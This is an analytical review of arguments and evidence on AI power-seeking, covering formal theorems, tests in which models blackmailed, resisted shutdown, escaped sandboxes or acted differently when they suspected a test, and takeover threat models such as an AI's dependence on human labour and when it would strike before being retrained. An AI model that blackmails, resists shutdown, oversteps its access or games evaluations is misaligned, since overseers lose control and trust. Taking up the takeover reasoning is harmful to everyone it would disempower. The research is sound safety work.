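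Turner went much further in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The theorem does not establish this. Turner and colleagues had written that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledged that nobody yet understood formally when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

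Even within their model, more power is not always better. In one small environment, a route that keeps three end states open gives an agent more power than a route that keeps only two open (3/4 compared with 2/3). But the three-state route is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

The original theorem covers only agents that act perfectly, which no real system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed this restriction by showing that similar tendencies appear in any decision-making process that is "retargetable", meaning that a change in its settings, such as its reward, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Useful training methods often have this property, because developers want to use them for many tasks. The extended result still depends on counting the possible settings, more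 of which lead to the larger set of outcomes than to the smaller one.

### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad challenges the counting. He imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there.

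Suppose the agent can reach ten end states by entering Dreamland and three others by staying out. The highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the 13, so 10 in 13 goals favour entering Dreamland.

| Choice | Option | End states | Share of goals that favour it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a shutdown state | Shut down | 1 | 25% | 0.50 |
| With a shutdown state | Stay on | 3 | 75% | 0.75 |
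| With Dreamland | Enter Dreamland | 10 | 77% | 0.91 |
| With Dreamland | Stay out | 3 | 23% | 0.75 |

The last column is again based on random rewards between 0 and 1. By this definition, an agent that spends eternity choosing between ten ways of counting sheep has more power than one that is free to act in the world.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem can respond in two ways, neither of which helps them. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would realise that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but it means giving up the assumption that a high reward could land on any state as easily as on any other, which the original result about shutdown also needs.

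The result of a counting argument depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. A modeller could treat shutdown as one state, or as a thousand states that differ only in the time the power went off. The machine would be the same in both models, but the share of goals that favour shutdown would be very different. The argument therefore needs some independent reason to think each state is equally likely to have a high reward.

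Dreamland does not show that a real AI would be willing to shut down. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would gain nothing from counting sheep, however many states Dreamland had, so it would stay out. But this conclusion depends on an assumption about what the AI wants, and the theorem was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad also objects that the theorem supports the wrong claim, namely that an AI already trying to disempower people will probably resist shutdown. That claim matters if someone proposes simply switching the AI off, but it gives no reason to think the AI would try to disempower people in the first place. An AI might resist shutdown by copying itself to another computer and then leave everyone alone.

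Defining power as the ability to achieve one's goals does not fill this gap. Any capable agent will try to improve its ability to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. To establish the third of Thorstad's claims, one has to show that the agent would need to control humanity to be satisfied, and that depends on its goals.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its rewards, since it acts on the rewards it has. The number of other possible arrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. He illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one, because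 his upbringing and capacity to learn made the swapped values unlikely.

Thorstad then adds two more crimes, blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. There are now 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options, as in the toy case above, and 18 of them make some crime the best option. But he is no more likely to commit a crime, because listing more crimes did not change how he acquired his values.

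This objection is convincing against the theorem on its own. How reassuring it is depends on whether AI training resembles a decent upbringing. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But a system can reach this conclusion without acting on it, as the previous section discussed.

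### How much survives without counting

Two philosophers have examined instrumental convergence using decision theory, the study of rational choice, instead of models of reward. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. According to the summary of his result in *The Veto Variable* (2026), random desires make some choices more likely but do not guarantee them.

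Thorstad reports that one of the biases Gallow identifies favours keeping options open. Gallow gives two reasons to doubt that this bias supports the takeover argument. First, disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Second, an agent can prefer to keep an option without wanting to make it as secure as possible, just as someone may want to be able to visit Paris next year without wanting to control the airline.

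Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's goals effectively and without giving anything up, every agent has a use for it, but it doesn't follow that every agent has a use for control of armies or power grids.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly considers single decisions, whereas the dangerous cases involve long sequences of decisions, in which an agent can gather resources early and use them later. They think his brief discussion of sequences does not fundamentally contradict the convergence thesis. But the size of the incentive remains unclear. *The Veto Variable* defends the idea that human override is a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal, but concedes that we can't predict what an AI will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its strength.

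In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) analyses sequences of decisions directly and finds some truth in the thesis. His agents choose between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A position gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he assigns them at random, favouring no outcome over another and ruling out no set of goals, except that the agent must care about something.

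He proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does, and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it. Tarsney thinks that several familiar instrumental goals roughly fit this pattern:

- **Survival.** A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one in which it does nothing. If it survives, it can still do nothing, but it can also act.
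- **Information.** An agent that learns something for free can ignore it and act as it would have done anyway, so it loses no options.
- **General resources.** Money, energy and computing power can help an agent pursue almost anything, although Tarsney admits that this requires more idealisation.

This argument for survival avoids the problem that Dreamland exposes. If an agent can enter Dreamland later, staying out for now gives it everything that entering would, plus whatever is outside, no matter how many states Dreamland has. Tarsney's argument depends on the agent still being able to choose the alternative later, which is often true of shutdown.

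His results also imply that some agents would take risks to gain power. If one position improves on another in every direction, any agent that cares about something would accept a sufficiently small risk of a bad outcome to reach the better position. But the theorem doesn't specify how small the risk must be, and it might have to be as small as one in a trillion.

### When it is unclear which option is more powerful

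The main limitation of Tarsney's positive results is that real choices usually close some options while opening others. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose, because agents with different goals want different kinds of power.

His proof uses an example with ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, which leaves each of the other nine at about 8.3%.

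An agent that is easy to please, hating one of the ten outcomes and happy with the other nine, would prefer the first position because it can eliminate the bad outcome there. In the second position, that outcome would still have an 8.3% chance of happening. An agent that is hard to please, and wants only one of the ten outcomes, would prefer the second position, where its chance of success is 25% rather than about 11%. We can't say which position a random agent would choose without knowing more about its goals.

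Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of limited use for predicting what AI will do, but he makes an important exception for absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any agent, even one that is easy to please. Near-absolute power is almost as good. If an AI had a good chance of getting such power, most goals would make the attempt tempting, unless the AI could already expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying.

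If future AI systems instead live in a complicated world of rivals, where even the strongest can't expect to gain anything like absolute power, the thesis predicts little. Seeking power would be risky and would mean giving up other good things, as it does for people. The strength of the argument about motive therefore depends on how capable AI becomes compared with everyone who might resist it. Someone who thinks a takeover would be nearly impossible also has a reason to doubt that AI would be motivated to attempt one.

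An agent can have near-absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Everyone then has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want incompatible things and will not defer to each other, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. Seeking power therefore leads to disempowering people only if goals conflict, and Tarsney leaves a formal account of when this would happen to future work.

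### Do trained agents avoid shutdown?

Random goals are a strange model of AI, because developers train systems for particular purposes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit an agent's training, meaning goals that the agent's behaviour during training was the best way to achieve.

More than one goal can fit the same training, as with the program that learned to collect shields. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end.

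Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Shutdown yields a reward only once. If the agent carries on, it can reach other states and return to them repeatedly, collecting a reward each time. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must have a higher reward than any of these other states. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of those states creates a new goal that favours carrying on. The new goal still fits the agent's training, because the training included none of these states.

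If the agent can keep returning to *n* states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is 75% with three such states, as in the toy case, and 99% with 99.

The result shows that training does not automatically remove the incentive that Turner and colleagues found. But Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions. They assume that the agent learns a goal, cares a great deal about the future and cannot return from the new situation to anything it met in training. They also assume that training selects at random from all the goals that fit.

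That last assumption is hard to accept because it means training has no influence on what the agent values in new situations. A goal in this model is a list of rewards, one for each state, and training constrains only the rewards for states the agent visited. An agent that had learned to avoid harming people in a million situations would be no more likely to avoid it in a new one. Real systems carry over patterns from training, although sometimes the wrong ones. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level, as it had in training, rather than adopting a random goal.

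*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a reason to expect training to favour dangerous goals. Suppose a system already has broad, misaligned goals and understands that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour. It will behave well in training, and the high rewards it earns will reinforce the goals that led it to do so. When it notices that training is over, it can seek power more openly. This argument would explain how such goals survive training, and it doesn't depend on counting states. It does assume that the system acquired those goals earlier in training, a claim the paper defends separately.

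### Which kinds of agent the argument fits

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the argument is strongest for open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space, such as "maximise pleasure" as opposed to "have fun tonight". An agent with an open-ended goal can always use more resources, so it has a reason to prefer extreme power to a moderate amount. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI with such goals.

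This is part of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply to Nate Sharadin, who argues that AI would usually gain little from extreme power compared with moderate power. He says that seeking power has drawbacks, and that an AI might do better with methods designed for its particular task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks of disempowering humanity would be small for an AI sufficiently superior to people. They add that an AI could use a specialised method and seek power as well. Similarly, drinking water may be the most important way for people to stay alive, but they look after their health in other ways too.

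The claim that an AI would lose little by seeking power is reasonable if it is close to absolute power, which is also the case where Tarsney expects the thesis to be most predictive. The claim is much weaker for an AI that would have to defeat armies, rival systems and suspicious owners, because it could lose everything it wanted if it failed.

Whether a goal with a fixed target avoids the problem depends on how the AI pursues it. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips and tries to maximize the probability of having them. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, and then guard them against theft. Each precaution would raise the probability slightly. The AI would have a reason to stop only if it treated some level of confidence as good enough, or if the extra certainty was not worth the effort to it.

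How far into the future an agent's goals extend also matters. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess should not spend the game raising money to invest in better chess-playing. Taking over the world is worthwhile only for an agent that values the distant future enough. People often plan several years ahead but rarely a hundred, so Grace expects the economic incentive to build AI with very long-term goals to be limited. She accepts that such goals might still arise from training meant to produce shorter-term ones.

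Grace also questions whether useful AI has to be the kind of agent these theorems describe. A perfect maximiser judges every action by how much it helps with its goal, so it has a reason to control anything that could affect that goal. If one such agent wanted everything to be red and another wanted everything to be a cube, they could in principle agree to make red cubes, but they would still compete for energy if either project might run short of it.

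She contrasts this with what she calls "weak pseudo-agents", which make some result more likely without searching for every way to bring it about. One example is a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north." It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so and would have no reason to stop its owners from selling it. Similarly, an AI that managed a supermarket chain might forecast sales and plan strategy much as a good executive does, without considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains.

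Companies have some reason to prefer systems like these. If maximisers tend to cause terrible side effects whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they are also likely to cause smaller problems that annoy customers. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unpredictable ways. But Grace thinks companies will probably build systems more goal-directed than would be best for society, because other people will bear some of the harm.

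Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that this kind of limited agency would last in very capable AI. Planning is a flexible way to solve problems, so they expect any AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work to be able to plan, and a system that plans can recognise when power would be useful. They argue that even a system that ran entirely on learned habits might seek power, because training selects habits that help achieve goals. They cite the theorem of Turner and colleagues to support this last point, so it is open to the objections above. Their point about planning is stronger, but a system could recognise the value of power without pursuing it at any cost.

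They do accept that an AI may be less drawn to extreme power if its goals are limited or it is not a consistent maximiser. Grace likewise doubts that an inconsistent system would reliably turn itself into a maximiser. A system that noticed it preferred apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples might adjust one comparison and remain just as inconsistent.

The argument from instrumental convergence is therefore strongest for an AI that plans well, has open-ended and long-term goals, gives little weight to what people want, and has a real chance of near-absolute power. The theorems don't show that most AI systems will be like this. But Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of them seek power, and an economy full of AI systems with modest ambitions could still contain a few with larger ones. Tarsney similarly argues that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent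 agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

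## What tests of current models show about motive

The theorems about power concern idealised agents, many of them with goals picked at random. Researchers can also put existing language models in situations where misbehaving would keep them running or help them finish a job, and count how often they misbehave. Explaining the misbehaviour is harder than counting it, because several causes can produce the same act. A model that disables its off switch might have a lasting preference for staying on. It might also be putting its assigned task above everything else, misreading which instruction takes priority, or continuing a familiar kind of story about machines. An experiment is evidence about motive only if its results help distinguish between some of these causes.

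### An office agent facing replacement

In the best-known experiment, Claude resorted to blackmail. Anthropic published the experiment in June 2025, in a post that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints in part. The researchers had each model handle e-mail at a fictional company, gave it a harmless business goal, and let it send messages without approval. From the e-mails, the model could learn that an executive with an embarrassing secret was about to replace it. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to reveal the secret.

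Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models from several developers. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In other scenarios, models engaged in corporate espionage and, in an extreme case, took actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic had not seen this kind of behavior in real use of its own or other companies' models.

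In the main version of the study, the model faced both replacement and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's new plans. When the researchers removed both as a control, most of the models never resorted to blackmail, so the models were not simply using any secret they found. Either pressure alone produced some blackmail. In some runs with only the threat of replacement, the e-mails even said that the successor would pursue the same goal.

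Those runs are hard to explain by purely instrumental motives, because Russell's coffee robot would have no reason to resist a replacement that was going to fetch the coffee anyway. Training may have given the models some preference for continuing to exist. Or the models may have learned from human writing how a threatened employee, or a threatened computer in a film, tends to behave, which is close to Boudry's role-play explanation. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

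It also tested only a response to an imminent event. As acknowledged in the post, a model might instead act over a longer period against people who posed no immediate threat, and the blackmail scenario gave no opportunity for that. A takeover would require behaviour much more like this second kind. A model that resorts to blackmail under an immediate threat is a security problem, but that doesn't show it would have spent the previous year accumulating power.

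### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test without a villainous executive or a secret. It asked models to solve a series of short problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

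*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. In the most extreme case, a model did so in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. How often this happened varied greatly between models, and also for a single model when the researchers reworded the instructions.

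Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the wording of the instructions explained the result. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out in Palisade's test. The model treated solving the problems as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle to it. When the team added a sentence saying that complying with shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting altogether. The team concluded that Gemini had made a misguided attempt to do its job, and saw no need to suppose that it was protecting itself.

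Palisade had already tried something similar. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes increasingly forceful instructions. One politely asked the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. A later one said that it "MUST" do so, and the last added that this should take priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, still often disobeyed.

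In Palisade's later trials, models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's request. This result, too, is hard to explain by ambiguity alone, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority than user requests. If the models had merely been unsure which instruction took priority, moving the shutdown instruction there should have helped.

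The two groups disagree less than it may appear. Palisade's title attributes resistance to incomplete tasks, and Google DeepMind also found that the model was trying to finish its task. Neither result is evidence of a general survival drive, which would appear even when a model had nothing left to do. The models behaved like Russell's coffee robot, resisting shutdown in order to finish a job, but this kind of resistance can still prevent people from switching a model off.

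This narrower explanation makes the problem look easier to fix, since a developer can rewrite an instruction. That fix would be less reliable if a model had acquired the competing goal in training, because the goal would not be in the prompt. Neither Palisade's test nor Google DeepMind's reanalysis examined that case. A more informative experiment would train a model to pursue a goal, then order it to shut down without mentioning that goal.

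*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review of these results, separates three claims that people may want to base on them:

- Some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations.
- Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
- Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

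Palisade's trials support the first claim. They give some support to the second, although most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. They give very little support to the third. A model that ignores a shutdown message to answer another arithmetic question has not faced a choice that would obviously do enormous harm to people, and its values might affect what it does then. The step from the first claim to the third resembles the one Thorstad criticised, from pursuing some power to pursuing a catastrophic amount of it.

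### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, think the whole field has been too quick to draw conclusions. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects produced striking stories of chimpanzees that seemed to combine signs creatively. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs imitated what the teachers had just signed.

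Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on AI. Papers rely on anecdotes, such as one memorable transcript, instead of reporting how often a behaviour occurs. They often lack a control condition to show whether the supposed cause matters. They have no strong theory of what scheming is or what evidence would count against it. They also describe models in mental terms, such as "wanting" or "deceiving", which assumes the conclusion.

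The criticism applies unevenly to the experiments above. The evidence from more than 100,000 trials is not anecdotal, and the office study compared versions with and without a threat. But Summerfield and colleagues object to language like Anthropic's statement that harmful behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". A model's written reasoning can show that it generated a plan before acting, but it is weaker evidence that a stable intention produced the plan, because a small change to the story might lead the model to generate a quite different one. In Palisade's test, adding one sentence completely changed Gemini's behaviour.

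Better controls would help both sceptics and believers. A model's cooperation with shutdown is uninformative if the experiment gave it no reason to resist, just as blackmail is uninformative if the scenario offered no other way out. The criticism also doesn't make the behaviour harmless. Even someone who doubts that a model "wanted" to break into a computer needs to know whether it will do so again.

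### When tests reached real people

In 2026, several models acted against real systems while people were testing their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened in tests from the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had misconfigured the environment, leaving it connected to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

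Claude had false information in those four cases, so they are ambiguous evidence about motive, since an agent that attacks what it has been told is a practice target isn't defying anyone. A separate incident at UK AISI is harder to excuse this way. Its testers asked Claude Mythos 5, an advanced Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access as a tool. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes "sustained action against real people" and says this was one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened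 internet access and introduced real-time monitoring.

In both sets of tests, the testers removed the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour. The tests do show that a model can cause harm nobody requested while pursuing a goal it was given.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models. The faults are motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had seen signs of this before in Mythos 5. According to the model's system card, in which Anthropic reports its tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis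 of its internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

That last finding suggests that misunderstood instructions don't explain everything. It is also a real case of a model knowing a norm without following it. But the models were still pursuing their users' goals, and nothing in these reports indicates that any model was gathering resources for a project of its own. The argument for takeover depends on either such a project or a task so open-ended that power over people would help with it.

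### Leaving the sandbox

Anthropic has since built a test for this kind of overreach. Agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks they can use. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving agents routine jobs in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Something outside each sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help with the job.

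杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, on the news site DoNews, that the test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a second, secure sandbox that protects real systems. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or give it permission to use what it finds. The researchers distinguish between reaching outside, using something found there, and using it without any reasonable claim to authorisation.

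Only the last of these counts as misaligned. Mythos 5 did it in 25.8% of tests and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%. These newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they exploited what they found far less often than the earlier models did.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a different measure, from the November release of Mythos 5.2. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, that model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two sets of percentages are not interchangeable, but both fell by more than a factor of ten within a few model versions.

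This is some of the best evidence for LeCun's prediction that developers will notice bad behaviour and correct it. More capable models were no more inclined to overreach here, and simple precautions helped. Agents reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described it, stated its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. 杨 reports misalignment rates of 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 when two further safeguards were added: a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action.

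There are reasons to be cautious about the trend. Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models did better, though its researchers suspect that training on examples and exercises about respecting boundaries played a part. If so, the models may have learned a general respect for limits, or they may have learned to recognise situations like those in the exercises. The company also runs the test before each release to decide what to fix, so a good score will gradually become weaker evidence about situations unlike those in the test. Finally, the jobs were routine, and none offered an agent anything like the near-absolute power that, according to Tarsney, would tempt agents with most goals.

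### Models that suspect a test

All of these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere, which has become harder to defend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, and that details such as unrealistic data or tool responses can give the test away.

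A model can mention the possibility of a test and then act exactly as it would have done anyway. Anthropic therefore also measures whether the suspicion affects what a model does. A reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the reviewer could connect the suspicion to a concrete choice. In a critical post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the shares of transcripts that reached this level:

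| Model | Transcripts in which suspicion of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the choices changed, or by how much. The omission matters because suspicion could push behaviour either way. In the 2025 office experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. That gap is what one would expect from a model that behaves better under examination, although the researchers did not control which runs fell into which group. The hacking incidents suggest the opposite danger. A model that has been told it is in a simulation may take risks that it would avoid if it had reason to think real people could be hurt.

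A hypothetical example shows how much less a good test result tells us if the model may suspect it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden wish for power, and that such a model misbehaves in half of the tests it mistakes for real use but never when it suspects a test. A model without that wish always behaves well. If the model never suspects a test, one clean result lowers the probability of a hidden wish for power from 10% to about 5%, and twenty lower it almost to zero. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, one clean result lowers the probability only to 9.8%, and twenty lower it to about 7%.

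The example assumes that the model conceals its behaviour, so it is not evidence that any real model does. In the published document that sets out Claude's values, Anthropic instructs Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, a model's suspicion that it was being tested would not make the results less reliable. But the usual way to check this is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in situations it believes are real, and such situations are increasingly hard to create. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

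Records of ordinary use avoid part of the problem, because real tasks have the detail that staged ones lack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring flagged actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and that these actions served the user's task, not an independent goal. This is better evidence against a constant, active drive for power than clean results from laboratory tests. It is weaker evidence against a model that would seek power only when it had a good chance of success, since ordinary office work rarely offers one. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents.

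Monitoring real use also depends on being able to follow what a model is doing. Developers commonly have a second model read an agent's actions and its written reasoning, and block anything dangerous. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses UK AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. It found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

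## Would an AI that killed its human workforce destroy itself?

An AI that wanted power, and could hide this from its monitors, would still run on machines that people maintain. If it killed everyone tomorrow, it would soon lose its electricity and probably fail. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues from this that both sides can lose a war. It was responding to the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing to a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead".

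### The dependence argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI needs electricity, and new chips to replace the ones that wear out.
2. People supply both, and AI systems can't yet do so on their own.
3. An AI with long-term goals has to survive in order to keep pursuing them.
4. Therefore, such an AI would not kill the people who sustain it until it was confident that it could replace them.

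The first two premises are clearly true today. Power plants need staff and spare parts, and other people make the parts. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few key companies at each step. Engineers learned much of the knowledge on the job and keep it in their heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

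Cotra takes the risk of takeover seriously, but in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she agrees that AI would have to become self-sufficient before it killed everyone, or it would not survive either. This doesn't reassure her, because she thinks an AI that still depended on people could do a great deal of harm.

### Could an AI get around its dependence?

One objection is that a superintelligence could learn to run power plants and chip factories itself. AI Impacts replies that it would have to practise first, because otherwise it would be staking its future on untested skills. Better robot hands would help, but most people have excellent hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn. People would also be able to see the AI practising, since it is much easier to tell whether an AI is manufacturing chips than whether it is lying about its goals.

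But people might see the practice and approve of it. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes a company that gives away home repairs so that wearable sensors can record the work as training data for robots. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own production once AI can do the work, because this would be faster and cheaper. An AI that wanted independence might therefore get much of it without doing anything suspicious. Depending on a workforce also doesn't stop anyone from trying to replace it. Uber spent years trying to develop driverless cars while it relied on its drivers, who kept working for it.

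The AI might not need every skill in advance. In the LessWrong comments on AI Impacts' post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, one reader suggests that an AI could start with enough automated industry to give it years to learn the rest. If it had its own power supply and a warehouse of spare chips, it would still risk destroying itself, but the risk would be lower than AI Impacts assumes.

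Alternatively, the AI could persuade or force people to keep working until it could replace them. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live all over the world and may have very different loyalties. This would be much harder than winning over a small group of its choosing.

This reply would be stronger if the AI had to persuade people to do something new. Miners and power-plant engineers are already paid to do the work that AI depends on, and they could keep doing it without knowing who ultimately gave the orders. Carlsmith lists payment and promises among the ways a power-seeking AI could use human labour. Payment already works on a small scale. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical jobs. The site had more than 11,000 advertisements. One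 agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power or to kill everyone. That is fair for most goals, but an AI can achieve some long-term goals without surviving. If it wanted above all to end industrial pollution forever, it could kill everyone, and the factories would stay stopped whether or not it was still running. AI Impacts also acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do something similar.

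### Acting too early, or by mistake

The argument assumes that an AI can safely wait until it is ready. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers may retrain an AI or abandon it for a newer model, so waiting has risks too.

Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of keeping its machines running without people if it acts now, and a 90% chance if it lasts three more years and acts then. If there is a 40% chance each year that its developers retrain or replace it, it has about a 22% chance of lasting three years with its goals intact. Waiting then gives it about a 19% chance of success overall, so it would do better to act now. If the yearly risk is only 10%, waiting is the better choice, with about a 66% chance of success.

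Even an AI in a hurry would do better to take control and keep the workers alive, if it can, than to kill everyone. Time pressure is therefore more a reason to expect an early takeover than an early extermination. The exception would be an AI that could kill people but not control them.

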